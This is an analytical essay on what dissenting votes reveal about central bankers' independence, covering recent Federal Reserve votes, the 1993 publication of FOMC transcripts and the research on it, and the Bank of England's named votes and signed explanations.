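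The June vote also hid a difference of opinion. All twelve members voted to leave rates unchanged, but nine of the 18 officials who submitted forecasts expected an increase by the end of the year, the journalist Paulina Durán reported. Six weeks later, three members voted to raise rates.

Press reports compared several of these votes with much older ones, but the comparisons need care. Axios' *Fed holds rates steady amid the most dissents in decades* (2026) reported that April's four dissents were the most since October 1992. The count is right, but only Miran opposed the interest rate decision, so the vote on rates was in effect 11–1, the same as in March.

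Gioino reported in Fortune in October 2026 that a governor and a bank president had dissented on the same side for the first time since 1992. The headline left out "on the same side," although governors and presidents had dissented in opposite directions at three meetings in the previous thirteen months. Gioino mentions October 2025 and April 2026, and de Chazal's list adds December 2025. At the 1992 meeting, Governor Lawrence Lindsey and bank president Jerry Jordan wanted an immediate cut, while Governor John LaWare and bank president Thomas Melzer dissented in the other direction.

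Warsh faced three dissents in his first two meetings as Fed chairman, half as many as Paul Volcker, who faced two at his first meeting in 1979 and four at his second. Burns (2026) reports these figures in *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970*, but bases that headline on how many members voted against each chairman at the first meeting with any dissent. By that measure, Warsh had three, at his second meeting, and Volcker had two.

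### Were the dissents for higher rates resistance to the President?

The April vote went against Trump's wish for rate cuts, and Axios presented it as a sign of resistance to them. The three bank presidents who dissented probably had other reasons. Bank presidents have long tended to dissent for tighter policy, so three more such dissents would have been unremarkable under any U.S. president. Trump also has less power over bank presidents than over governors, since he does not nominate them.

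The timing also suggests that the April dissenters were responding to inflation rather than defying Trump. All three had voted for the Fed's January and March statements, which contained the sentence they opposed in April. Trump's pressure was already months old by January, so members who wanted to defy him could have objected then. Annual consumer price inflation, however, rose from 2.4% in January to 4.2% in May, mostly because the Iran war raised oil prices, according to CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation*. The Fed called inflation "somewhat elevated" in March and dropped the word "somewhat" in April, which is about when members who cared only about inflation would have started to object.

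Cook's dissent is stronger evidence of independence, because a governor trying to keep her job by pleasing the President would not have voted for a higher rate. It was her first dissent since joining the Fed in 2022, and it came six days before the midterm elections and less than three weeks after Trump set up the committee to consider firing her. Laura Ullrich, an economist who used to work at the Richmond Fed, told Gioino that Cook's vote had surprised her but Hammack's had not.

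Cook's earlier record makes it less likely that her October 2026 vote for a rate rise was a vote against Trump rather than a vote on the merits. In September 2025, weeks after he first tried to remove her, she voted for a rate cut. She also voted for the next two cuts, though she could have joined Schmid in opposing them. In July 2026, three colleagues voted for a rise and she did not. The case for a rise was stronger by October because consumer price inflation had increased from 3.4% in August to 3.7% in September. Hammack, who faced no attempt to remove her, reached the same conclusion from the same data.

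None of this rules out a dissent timed for the hearing. Cook publicly argues that Trump wants to remove her because of interest rates, and a well-publicised vote for a higher rate helps her make that case. An outsider who suspected a staged dissent in October could cite that motive, but one vote is too little evidence to settle the matter.

### Were the dissents for lower rates a sign of dependence?

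Miran dissented at all six meetings he attended, according to Kaohoon International's *Fed Maintains Rates as Policymakers Display Deepest Split in Decades*. Each time, he wanted a rate a quarter of a percentage point below the majority's, whether the majority voted to cut or hold. His votes matched what the President wanted more consistently than any other member's, yet a count of dissents alone would rank him as the most independent member of the committee.

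The earlier example assumed that a compliant adviser always agrees with the decision, which is true only if the person the adviser wants to please controls it. At the Fed, a member who followed the President would have dissented whenever the majority refused to do what the President wanted.

In a second example, also with invented numbers, the committee has set a higher rate than the President wants. An outsider thinks a member is equally likely to be independent or to follow the President. A member who follows the President usually votes for a lower rate but sometimes joins the majority to avoid attention.

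| The member's vote | Chance if independent | Chance if following the President | Probability that the member is independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a lower rate | 10% | 70% | 0.13 |
| With the majority | 80% | 28% | 0.74 |
| For a higher rate | 10% | 2% | 0.83 |

Because the President wants lower rates, a dissent for higher rates raises an outsider's estimate of the member's independence, while a dissent for lower rates sharply reduces it. Voting with the majority also raises the estimate, because the majority is refusing the President. If he wanted higher rates, the same dissents would support the opposite conclusions.

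The example is unfair to a member who sincerely favours low rates. Suppose such a member would vote for a lower rate on the merits 60% of the time. One dissent for a lower rate then leaves the probability of independence at 0.46, almost where it started. Even six in a row, if each vote is a separate judgment, make dependence only about two and a half times as likely as independence. If the outsider had expected the member to hold ordinary views, as in the table, the same six dissents would make dependence more than 100,000 times as likely. An outsider's conclusion about Miran therefore depends almost entirely on their prior beliefs about his economics.

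Only a vote against the President's wishes could have distinguished between the two explanations, and Miran never cast one. Trump gave Miran's seat to Warsh in May 2026, as inflation was reaching its highest level in three years, so nobody can know whether Miran would have voted for the interest rate rise in September.

Waller, another Trump appointee, warned in November 2025 that the public might soon see the FOMC's "least groupthink" in a long time (quoted by de Chazal). He dissented for a cut in January 2026, but returned to the majority in March and joined the vote to raise rates in September. The September vote, though unanimous, makes it much more likely that he meant his January dissent, because it shows that his views moved with inflation.

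### What the unanimous rise revealed

The same vote was also the best available test of Warsh's independence. Trump had appointed him to cut rates and had issued his trade threat only about two weeks before the meeting. Warsh then voted with the other eleven members for the Fed's first rate rise since July 2023, which a member who followed the President would rarely do. The Straits Times wrote that this would probably ease doubts about whether he would delay raising rates out of deference to Trump.

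Two considerations make the vote a somewhat weaker sign of independence. Warsh may have had little choice, since 16 of the 18 officials who submitted forecasts in September expected at least one more rise by the end of the year. If he knew he would lose, he could have voted for the rise to avoid the embarrassment of dissenting from his own committee. Defying Trump may also have been less risky for Warsh than it would have been for Powell, because Trump had given Warsh more leeway, according to the Washington Examiner.

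Warsh's press conference is harder to explain as only an attempt to avoid defeat, because that did not require him to take a harder line than his colleagues. The officials' forecasts implied one more rate rise in 2026 and none in 2027, but he signalled that he would go further if inflation required it. The Dow Jones share index fell 1.2% that day, and CBS News attributes investors' unease to the gap between the forecasts and what he said.

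Warsh uses both agreement and disagreement as evidence in the committee's favour. He called the July and October meetings a "family fight", having promised a good one before he became chairman. In September he told reporters that the unanimous vote "shows our resolve". Both can be true, but if unanimity shows resolve, an outsider may reasonably ask whether a 10–2 vote shows less of it.

### Did the dissents change anyone's confidence in the Fed?

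Most claims about how these votes affected the Fed's credibility come from commentators. Market prices are better evidence, though each moved for several reasons at once.

Inflation compensation, the extra yield that investors require on ordinary Treasury bonds over inflation-protected ones, rises when they expect more inflation. According to the July 2026 minutes, longer-term inflation compensation stayed stable and consistent with the Fed's 2% target between the June and July meetings. By then Trump had been trying to remove a governor for almost a year, and the committee had split 8–4 in April. Investors evidently still believed that the Fed would control inflation in the long run. The dissents may have helped to reassure them or made no difference.

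The short-term measure fell notably after June's 12–0 vote, and the minutes contain two explanations. The manager of the Fed's market operations reported that investors attributed the fall partly to the strong resolve they perceived in the committee's June statement and press conference. The Fed's staff attributed it largely to technical factors, such as the delay before inflation data affect the bonds' payments. Only the first explanation concerns credibility, and it is based on the statement and press conference rather than the vote.

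The July 2026 meeting came closest to a natural experiment. The committee made the same decision as in June and described the economy in identical sentences, but the vote was 9–3 instead of 12–0. However, investors had put the chance of a rate increase at about one in three, so the decision to hold gave them a reason to expect lower rates while the three dissents gave them a reason to expect higher ones. Any change in prices after the announcement combined the two effects.

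In October investors expected the Fed to hold rates but did not expect the dissents. *Fed Holds Rates, but with 2 Dissenters* (Richter, 2026) reports that the ten-year Treasury yield immediately rose by 0.04 percentage points. But the Fed had also changed its description of economic growth from "solid" to "strong", which was another reason to expect higher rates. Speeches had mattered far more in the weeks before. After the September rise, investors put the chance of another rise in October above 70%, Mint reports. Two members of the majority, John Williams and Philip Jefferson, then said that the Fed had bought time to assess the economy, and investors' estimate fell below 30%.

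None of these figures isolates the effect of a dissent or shows whether investors thought Cook, Miran or Warsh voted on the merits.

Outsiders will soon have fewer votes by which to judge members. Richter reports that Warsh plans to reduce the number of rate-setting meetings from eight a year to seven in 2027 and six in 2028. Warsh argued in July that longer gaps would let more information accumulate between decisions. A new governor would also take longer to build a record like Cook's, in which earlier votes for cuts help outsiders interpret a later vote for a rise.

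## What happened when Federal Reserve deliberations became public in 1993

Much of what economists know about hidden dissent at the Federal Reserve comes from meeting transcripts that most FOMC members did not know existed until October 1993. Once they found out, they had to assume that outsiders would eventually read everything they said. Economists have compared the discussions before and after that date to see whether people disagree less when they expect their words to become public.

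### How members found out

Until 1976, the Fed released a detailed memorandum of each meeting's discussion after five years. The committee then stopped producing them because it thought the benefits did not justify the cost, according to a Federal Reserve memo. From then on, the public saw only the votes and a summary. Staff still taped the meetings to help them write the summary. They transcribed the tapes and later recorded over them, but kept the transcripts.

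In 1993 Henry Gonzalez, chairman of the House Banking Committee, was campaigning to make the Fed more open. The Los Angeles Times' *Banking & Finance* (1993) reported that his committee was considering a bill to make the FOMC release a videotape and a full transcript within 60 days. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fed's Secretive Decisions Need `Sunshine'* reported that insiders had told his staff that written transcripts already existed, contrary to the Fed's official position. Most FOMC members learned of the transcripts in a conference call on October 15, four days before Chairman Alan Greenspan and 15 colleagues testified to Gonzalez's committee.

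Greenspan opposed quick disclosure. He said the Fed would like to be completely open, but "we wouldn't be able to do our job" if it were, according to American Banker's *More disclosure would hamstring Fed, Greenspan tells banking committee*. He also predicted that members who feared publication would stop testing half-formed ideas, leaving "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". HuffPost's *The Seventeen Year Lie* accuses him and other officials of misleading Congress about the records.

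In November 1993 the committee agreed to publish transcripts once they were five years old, after tidying the syntax and removing confidential information. American Banker's *FOMC agrees to issue meeting transcripts five years old or more* reported that the committee had not decided how to treat future meetings. It did not formally commit to publishing those transcripts until February 1995, but Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) argue in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* that members took publication for granted from November 1993.

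Researchers treat this as a natural experiment because pressure from Congress caused the change, rather than concern inside the Fed about how members debated. The change also surprised most members, although Hansen and colleagues name four who had known about the transcripts earlier in 1993. One participant recalled in Forbes that he had thought the small microphones in the table were for amplifying voices in a large room. The archive contains the same people speaking both when they thought they were in private and when they knew they were not.

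The five-year delay in publishing transcripts narrows the possible reasons for the change in members' behaviour. Investors cannot trade on a five-year-old debate, so members had little reason to address their remarks to investors. They did have reason to think about how future employers, colleagues and historians would judge them, a motive economists call career concerns.

### How an audience could change what members say

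A member who wants to look competent may simply prepare better. In a model by the economist Bengt Holmström, which Hansen and colleagues use, people work harder when outsiders learn more about their ability from watching them. The weight that outsiders put on a person's next performance is

$$\frac{h_\varepsilon}{h_t + h_\varepsilon}$$

where $h_t$ measures how much they already know about her and $h_\varepsilon$ how clearly they can see the performance. Suppose that publication raises $h_\varepsilon$ from 0.25 to 1. For a newcomer with $h_t = 1$, the weight rises from 20% to 50%. For a veteran with $h_t = 9$, it rises from about 3% to 10%. Publication should therefore make newcomers prepare more, and veterans only a little more. Hansen and colleagues call this the discipline effect.

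A committee member may also agree with her colleagues more in public than she would in private. Suppose outsiders think she is equally likely to be strong, picking the better of two interest rates 90% of the time, or weak, picking it 60% of the time. They know that one of her colleagues picks it 80% of the time. If they never learn which rate was better, they can judge her only by comparing her with him. She would agree with him 74% of the time if she were strong and 56% if she were weak, so agreement raises the probability that she is strong from 0.50 to 0.57, while disagreement lowers it to 0.37. Agreeing therefore makes her look better, even when she is sure he is wrong.

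If outsiders do learn which rate was better, her colleague's choice no longer matters. The probability that she is strong becomes 0.60 if she was right and 0.20 if she was wrong, so she does best to back the rate she believes in. However, the example assumes that outsiders don't realise everyone is conforming. If they did, they would stop treating agreement as a sign of competence.

The member in this example does not know whether she is strong. Levy (2007) studied committees whose members do know their own ability, and found that publicity makes them take contrarian positions more often. Contradicting the expected answer suggests that a member has good information of her own, so weak members have a reason to do it too. Visser and Swank (2007) studied committees whose members do not know their own ability, and found that publicity encourages conformity. Members who want the committee to look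 competent present a united front, because a visible split reveals that some of them were badly informed.

The US Supreme Court of the late 1800s appears to have behaved like this. Researchers cited by Meade found a dissent rate of 40% in the justices' private conference votes but only 9% in their published decisions.

Members may also want a reputation for being tough on inflation, as well as for competence. In a model by Sibert (2003), newcomers to a central bank committee take a hard line on inflation so that the public will expect less of it. If the model is right, a newcomer's dissent for a higher rate could be meant to build her reputation, and outsiders should give it less weight as evidence of what she thought the economy needed.

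Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, add that members want to hide their biases. A hawk who wants to appear to be an expert will sometimes recommend a lower rate than she would like, and a dove a higher one. Publicity would then reduce disagreement by making members' recommendations less biased, which is a much better reason for agreement than fear of standing out.

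These models produce different results because they make different assumptions about what members know about themselves, what outsiders eventually learn, and what members want outsiders to believe. The Fed does not fully match any model's assumptions. By the time a transcript appears, readers know what happened to inflation and unemployment, but they cannot observe what would have happened at a different interest rate.

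### Did members voice less disagreement?

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, were the first to test such a model on the 1993 change. They used 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997, all chaired by Greenspan, and compared how often participants voiced disagreement with his proposals before and after the change. Participants became less willing to disagree. Their 2004 working paper of the same title reported this for both the interest rate and the "bias", the committee's signal about its next move.

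Iaryczower and colleagues estimated the size of the effect over a longer period, using 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. They counted a participant as disagreeing if the interest rate he or she recommended differed from the chairman's by at least a quarter of a percentage point. Governors disagreed 29% of the time before November 1993. After controlling for the economic forecasts available to members, the researchers found that disagreement then fell by about 10 percentage points among governors and, depending on the estimate, by only 2 to 4 points among bank presidents. The estimate for governors is imprecise, and its standard error is consistent with anything from almost no change to a fall of 19 points.

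Before-and-after comparisons mix the effect of publication with the effects of everything else that changed around 1993. Members have less to argue about in a calm economy. President Clinton was also appointing governors with more academic backgrounds, who may have argued differently. Controlling for forecasts removes only part of this problem.

Another weakness of the longer study, which its design makes hard to avoid, is that it treats every meeting before November 1993 as private. Until 1976 the Fed published its detailed memoranda after five years, the same delay it later adopted for transcripts, so members in the early 1970s also had reason to expect that the public would read their remarks. In one check the researchers drop the meetings from 1979 to 1992, but in most of the "private" years that remain, the Fed was still publishing the memoranda.

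Meade later corrected her 2005 figures for voiced disagreement, which covered the same years as her 2008 study with Stasavage. The correction does not mention the 2008 study, so it is unclear whether that study's estimates also need revising.

### Newcomers and veterans in the same meeting

Hansen and colleagues tried to separate the effect of publication from that of other changes by comparing members with each other. If newcomers care more about their reputations, publication should affect them more than it affects veterans. Anything that affects the whole committee, such as a recession, drops out of the comparison.

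They took the 19 members serving when the news broke and followed them for up to four years on either side, which gave 920 observations of one member at one meeting. They then estimated

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \eta E_{it} + \phi\,(T_t \times E_{it}) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is some feature of what member $i$ said at meeting $t$, $\alpha_i$ is that member's usual level, and $\delta_t$ captures whatever affected everybody at that meeting. $E_{it}$ is the member's years of experience in the Federal Reserve, and $T_t$ is 1 from November 1993 onward and 0 before. The coefficient of interest, $\phi$, measures how much the effect of experience changed once members expected publication.

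The researchers analysed the two main discussions at each meeting separately. Members prepared for the first, on the economy, over several weeks. In the second, on policy, they responded to a proposal Greenspan had just made. Discipline should therefore be easiest to see in the economic discussion, and conformity in the policy discussion.

The last column of the table shows how much more a newcomer changed than a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed. All figures are percentages of the average before November 1993.

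| What the researchers measured | Change for members as a whole | Extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Economic discussion: numbers mentioned | +53% | +48% |
| Policy discussion: numbers mentioned | +45% | +78% |
| Policy discussion: separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Policy discussion: questions asked | −29% | −52% |
| Policy discussion: estimated chance of voicing no disagreement | −1% (not significant) | +3.5% |

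After 1993, newcomers raised a wider range of topics in the economic discussion and a narrower range in the policy discussion. Relative to veterans, they said no fewer words about policy than before, but they gave their views in fewer, longer statements and cut back on questions much more than veterans did. This looks much like the scripted meeting Greenspan had predicted.

The evidence that newcomers also agreed more is weaker. The last row is based on each member's estimated chance of disagreeing, not on actual objections. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict disagreement from the topics members discussed, using 1,205 statements of preference that Meade had coded. The effect for newcomers is only about 3 percentage points, and it stayed the same size but lost statistical significance when the researchers sorted the transcripts into 70 topics instead of 40. When they used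 Meade and Stasavage's own record of who objected, they found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans. The estimated chance of disagreement also did not change for the committee as a whole, which fits poorly with Meade and Stasavage's main result.

Editing is another possible problem. From 1994, staff lightly edited the speakers' words to make the transcripts easier to read, according to the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee Transcripts* page. If they removed short interruptions, members would appear to make fewer statements even if they spoke as before. Woolley and Gardner (2017) also found fewer speakers per hundred words of transcript after the change, but editing could have affected their count too. Editing is a smaller problem for the comparison between newcomers and veterans, unless editors cut more from one group than the other.

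To check whether newcomers and veterans were already drifting apart, Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990. Almost none of the results were significant, which suggests they were not. But for numbers mentioned in the economic discussion, the false date produced an extra change for newcomers of 47.5%, close to the 48% for the real date. The researchers attributed this to noise because the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Still, the similarity makes the 48% figure weak evidence that newcomers prepared more. The figures for the policy discussion are more reliable, since there the false date made newcomers' use of numbers appear to fall.

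Publication might also have moved the real debate from the meetings into private conversations. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that the chairman used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Bank presidents, who work in other cities, had fewer such conversations. When Hansen and colleagues left the governors out of their analysis, their main results became stronger, so private meetings with governors probably do not explain those results.

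That finding is hard to reconcile with the later study. Iaryczower and colleagues found that disagreement fell more among governors than presidents, and estimated that the typical governor cares more about reputation. Hansen and colleagues thought presidents might be more sensitive. Perhaps governors moved their objections into those private conversations, so they voiced less disagreement in meetings without becoming more nervous as speakers. Neither study can test this, because nobody transcribed the conversations.

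### Did publication improve the advice?

If newcomers prepare more but object less, their contributions could become more or less useful. Hansen and colleagues tried to measure the net effect by tracking whose topics other members later took up. Their method resembles one that search engines have used to rank web pages, in which a link from an important page counts for more. After 1993, newcomers' influence on the committee's next policy discussion rose relative to veterans' by 0.8% to 5.5%, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. Their influence on Greenspan rose by 1.6% to 12.4%. The researchers conclude that discipline outweighed conformity, but they do not claim that monetary policy improved.

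Conformity itself could produce part of this result. The researchers infer influence when a member's topics in one policy discussion resemble those colleagues raise in the next. The committee often discusses the same topics at consecutive meetings, so a newcomer who starts talking like everyone else will seem to influence what colleagues say next time. This objection is weaker for their other measure, which tracks influence from the economic discussion to the policy discussion within one meeting. On that measure, newcomers' influence on the committee also rose, but the evidence that they influenced Greenspan was weak.

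Iaryczower and colleagues instead estimated how often members recommended the right policy. Their model assumes that either looser or tighter policy was right at each meeting, and they infer which from the economic forecasts and the pattern of recommendations. In the model, members do better overall when the public can read their deliberations, making fewer mistakes in recessions but more in booms.

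Most of the change in behaviour comes from members hiding their biases. The raw data show some sign of this, since the gap between the rates that presidents and governors recommended narrowed by about 0.06 percentage points after 1993. But whether a recommendation counts as right in the model depends partly on what the members themselves recommended, so a mistake they all made could count as a success.

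After 1993, bank presidents favoured lower interest rates when unemployment in their own region was high compared with the rest of the country, so publicity did not push them towards the centre in every respect. This pattern was not clear before then. As regional unemployment went from 3 percentage points below the national rate to 3.35 points above it, the median president's preferred interest rate went from 0.14 points above the committee's decision to 0.14 points below. Iaryczower and colleagues interpret this as presidents speaking partly to a local audience. Local directors choose the presidents, so if this interpretation is right, publication made them a little less independent. Presidents who expected their remarks to be read may instead have studied their regions more carefully.

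Ortiz and Rodrigo estimated the relationship between hidden dissent and later economic growth over successive 15-year periods. They found none in periods ending before 1994 and a positive one in those ending between 2005 and 2013, as one would expect if members disagreed for better reasons once they knew the public would read their deliberations. But because the periods overlap heavily, the test comes close to comparing just two stretches of history, and much else about the economy and the Fed differed between them.

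### Publishing votes, reasons and debates

The 1993 decision made the Fed's debates public. The Fed was already publishing votes by name, so we can learn little from the decision about whether naming dissenters makes members more or less willing to dissent. The decision also makes hidden dissent harder to measure, because the measurement depends on members saying what they think before they vote. If a member who used to object aloud and then vote with the majority now stays silent and votes the same way, the gap between the debate and the vote shrinks. Her vote would look more sincere to a reader of the transcripts, even though she disagrees as much as before.

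Judging by the models, members respond differently to each kind of record. Iaryczower and colleagues point out that when the public sees only the committee's decision, a member's view can affect her reputation only if she casts the deciding vote. She therefore has little to gain from conforming or showing off. Named votes reveal each member's position, which creates both temptations. Published reasons add pressure to prepare, since a member can write them in advance and readers can check them against the facts. A full transcript also exposes her questions and unfinished thoughts, and after 1993 newcomers cut back most on questions.

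Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing members' prepared statements but not their free discussion, and they cite the Bank of England's rules as an example. The recommendation is sensible, but the Fed never tried it. The Fed released both parts of its meetings together, so although newcomers behaved differently in prepared and unprepared discussion, the evidence doesn't show what they would have done if only one had become public. A newcomer who knew that outsiders would read only her prepared statement might have made that more cautious too.

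The effect of the delay's length is also untested. Five years is longer than a presidential term, so a president cannot use the transcripts to learn during that term which governors argued against him. The bill before Gonzalez's committee would have let him watch the meetings on videotape within 60 days.

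## Named votes at the Bank of England, and central banks that withhold names

The Bank of England gives outsiders more information for judging its rate-setters than the Federal Reserve does. The day after a meeting ends, it publishes every member's vote and a paragraph from each member explaining that vote. The Fed also names its dissenters at once, but its minutes come out three weeks later and don't identify who made each argument. Dissent is also more common at the Bank. In the first ten years of its rate-setting committee, members voted against the majority 14.5% of the time, compared with 6.4% on the Fed's committee, the FOMC, between 1957 and 2018.

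### How the Monetary Policy Committee votes and explains itself

The Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) has set the Bank's main interest rate, known as Bank Rate, since 1997. The government sets the 2% inflation target, and the committee decides how to meet it. Five of its nine members are internal: the Governor, three deputy governors and the chief economist. The other four, the external members, come from outside the Bank's staff.

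Harris and Spencer (2008), in *Decade of Dissent*, describe how members were appointed at the time. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, the UK's finance minister, chose the external members for renewable three-year terms. The Crown appointed the Governor and deputy governors for renewable five-year terms. The Governor filled the other two internal seats after consulting the Chancellor, who in practice had little say. On paper, the external members had the most reason to please the government, because it chose them directly and they needed its approval to stay beyond three years.

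The committee's designers wanted each member to answer for their own vote. Mervyn King, then Governor, said in 2007 that disagreement was inevitable and "a source of strength", as quoted in a column on MPC dissent on the economics website VoxEU. DeAnne Julius, a former external member, thought that individual accountability made people dissent. Without it, she said, members who had argued against a decision would "lose the incentive to make public their position at the voting stage". The behaviour she described resembles the hidden dissent that Meade found at the Fed.

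The minutes took their present form in November 2025, when they first included members' own explanations, according to Central Banking's *Bailey switches sides as BoE holds at 4% in 5–4 decision*. The minutes of that meeting, in the Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 4%* (2025), open with a summary of the discussion that attributes opinions only to "some members" or "most members". They then list by name which rate each member preferred and how each voted on the Governor's proposition. The members' signed explanations come last.

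Free discussion therefore stays anonymous, while members' prepared reasons are attributed to them by name. Hansen and colleagues recommended broadly this arrangement after studying the Fed's transcripts. After only nine meetings, it is hard to judge whether the paragraphs have made members more careful or more conventional.

### The two votes of August 2025

In August 2025 the Bank expected inflation to reach double its target, while job losses were getting worse. Business Day's *Bank of England cuts rate to 4% in 5-4 vote* (2025) reports that, for the first time in its history, the committee needed two votes to reach a decision. MNI (2025), a financial news service, reports each member's preference. Governor Andrew Bailey, Sarah Breeden, Swati Dhingra and Dave Ramsden wanted to cut Bank Rate from 4.25% to 4%. Megan Greene, Clare Lombardelli, Catherine Mann and Huw Pill wanted no change.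 Alan Taylor wanted a half-point cut, to 3.75%, so no option had the five votes it needed.

Bailey then narrowed the choice to a quarter-point cut or no change, and Taylor voted for the cut. MNI notes that Bailey could have settled the matter as Governor after the first round, but he preferred a second vote because the cut would clearly pass. The second vote gave the cut a majority, while a decision by the Governor would have had the support of only four of the nine members.

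Bailey's choice of options probably did not tilt the result. Taylor wanted a half-point cut, four members wanted a quarter-point cut and four wanted no change, so the median member wanted a quarter-point cut. That option beats no change by 5–4 if Taylor prefers a small cut to none, and it beats a half-point cut by 8–1 if the four who wanted no change prefer a small cut to a large one.

But a chairman who frames the choice has some power. If Bailey had offered only a half-point cut or no change, the quarter-point group would have had to pick between two rates it did not want. Eddie George, the committee's first chairman, made the proposal at each meeting and never lost a vote, and Harris and Spencer give this power as the likely reason.

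The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, August 2025* (2025) opens with the final result, a 5–4 vote to cut the rate to 4%. Taylor's vote counts as an assent, although he disagreed with the decision by as much as the four dissenters did. A month later, Stephen Miran was in the same position on the FOMC, wanting a half-point cut where the majority wanted a quarter, and he dissented. His dissent did not affect the outcome because his eleven colleagues had agreed on a rate, whereas the Bank of England's committee would have reached no decision if Taylor had held out. Because the same opinion can be recorded as an assent at one bank and a dissent at another, their dissent rates need to be compared with caution.

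### From the last cuts to the first rise

Fifteen months and ten meetings later, the whole committee wanted a higher rate. Because the record includes members' names and reasons, an outsider can trace how they reached that view.

The committee voted for no change by 7–2 in September 2025 and by 5–4 in November. In November, Bailey joined the four members who had opposed the August cut. He wrote in his paragraph that he still expected further cuts if the fall in inflation became more clearly established, but that a single month of good data was not enough. The other four in the majority were more worried that inflation would persist. Davis (2025), in *BoE Review*, an analysis for investors, therefore focused on Bailey and asked what it would take for him to support a cut in December. The committee cut in December by 5–4, with Bailey in the majority.

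In February 2026 the four members who had wanted a cut in November wanted another one. Economists polled by Reuters had expected a 7–2 vote for no change, but the vote was 5–4, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England holds rates after narrow 5-4 vote, signals reduction ahead*. Bailey said there should be scope for some further reduction during the year. The Iran war then pushed up energy prices, and the next vote for no change was unanimous. In April Pill dissented in favour of a rise, according to ActionForex's *BoE Holds at 3.75% as Pill Dissent for Hike*. By July Greene and Mann had joined him, and their reasons appear in the Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%* (2026).

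The committee split 6–3 again in September, according to the Bank's statement, reprinted in Dow Jones Newswires' *DOKUMENTATION/Erklärung der Bank of England zur Ratssitzung* (2026). Seven weeks later it voted 8–1 to raise the rate to 4%, and the one dissenter wanted 4.25% (Bank of England, *Monetary Policy Report*, November 2026). Support for a rise had grown from three members to all nine between one meeting and the next. Popowicz (2026) also notes this shift in *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023*.

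The table's fifth column gives the average rate members voted for minus the rate the committee set, in percentage points. A positive number means the dissenters wanted a higher rate.

| Meeting | Decision | Vote | What the dissenters wanted | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Cut to 4% | 5–4 | No change | +0.11 | Bank of England |
| September 2025 | No change | 7–2 | Cut of ¼ | −0.06 | Bank of England |
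| November 2025 | No change | 5–4 | Cut of ¼ | −0.11 | Bank of England |
| December 2025 | Cut to 3.75% | 5–4 | No change | +0.11 | Bank of England |
| February 2026 | No change | 5–4 | Cut of ¼ | −0.11 | The Business Times |
| March 2026 | No change | 9–0 | – | 0 | ActionForex |
| April 2026 | No change | 8–1 | Rise of ¼ | +0.03 | ActionForex |
| June 2026 | No change | 7–2 | Rise of ¼ | +0.06 | Bank of England |
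| July 2026 | No change | 6–3 | Rise of ¼ | +0.08 | Bank of England |
| September 2026 | No change | 6–3 | Rise of ¼ | +0.08 | Dow Jones Newswires |
| November 2026 | Rise to 4% | 8–1 | Rise of ½ | +0.03 | Bank of England |

### Do the dissenters know where rates are going?

King said that votes reflected how members interpreted the data and that the committee certainly did not use them to signal future rates. But votes can predict rates even if nobody intends them to. If some members respond to new information faster than others, the slower ones will tend to vote the same way later. The economist Petra Gerlach-Kristen found in 2004 that disagreement at the MPC's meetings could predict changes in interest rates, as Harris and Spencer report.

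The gap in the table is a simple way to look for this. For nine members who vote for rates $r_i$ when the committee sets the rate $r$, it is

$$g = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9} r_i - r$$

If dissenters lead the committee, Bank Rate should rise after positive gaps and fall after negative ones. Nine of the ten meetings from August 2025 to September 2026 had a dissent. After seven of those nine, Bank Rate next moved in the direction the dissenters wanted.

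Seven successes out of nine is weaker evidence than it appears, because the seven preceded only two changes in the rate. Five came before the rise of November 2026. One of those five was the December 2025 vote, when four members opposed a cut months before the war that eventually caused the rise, so their success owed much to luck. The four who opposed the August 2025 cut wanted the committee to stop cutting, and it did pause for two meetings, but its next move was another cut. The February 2026 dissenters wanted a cut, but the rate rose instead. They may still have been right about the economy given what they knew. Dissents can show where a committee is heading on present information, but not how an unforeseen event such as a war will change its course.

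The votes also did little to help predict when the rate would change. The committee changed the rate at the meeting straight after a dissent only twice, in December 2025 and November 2026. The gap was the same in the July and September 2026 votes, but only the September vote was followed by a rise. By November investors were nearly certain that a rise was coming, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England raises rates for first time since 2023*. They cannot have learned that from the tally, which had not changed since July. A proper test of whether dissents predict rates would therefore have to measure what they add to investors' existing forecasts, and eleven meetings are far too few for that.

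### What makes a member dissent

Harris and Spencer examined the MPC's first decade, from June 1997 to May 2007. In 121 meetings, members cast 1,057 votes, of which 153 were dissents. External members dissented in 22% of their votes and internal members in 9%. External members cast 73 of their 102 dissents for a lower rate, while internal members cast 41 of their 51 for a higher one.

One explanation is that external members are closer to the government, which may like low rates. Another is that internal members share an employer. Spencer found in earlier work that internal members were significantly more likely to vote as a bloc, perhaps because they agreed or because they disliked opposing people they worked with every day. The same two reasons could explain why the Fed's governors, who also work in one building, rarely dissent.

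The averages conceal large differences between individuals, however:

| Member | Type | Votes | Dissents for a lower rate | Dissents for a higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eddie George | Internal | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| Mervyn King | Internal | 121 | 0 | 13 |
| DeAnne Julius | External | 45 | 14 | 0 |
| Sushil Wadhwani | External | 37 | 13 | 0 |
| Stephen Nickell | External | 73 | 13 | 4 |
| Christopher Allsopp | External | 37 | 11 | 0 |
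| Willem Buiter | External | 36 | 8 | 9 |
| Richard Lambert | External | 34 | 0 | 0 |

Julius, Wadhwani, Nickell and Allsopp cast 51 of the 73 external dissents for a lower rate. Six of the fourteen external members dissented more often for a higher rate than for a lower one. Without King, internal members would have cast slightly fewer dissents for higher rates than external members did. Two decades later, whether a member is internal or external is no better a guide to how they vote. In November 2025, the four members who voted for a cut were two deputy governors and two external members.

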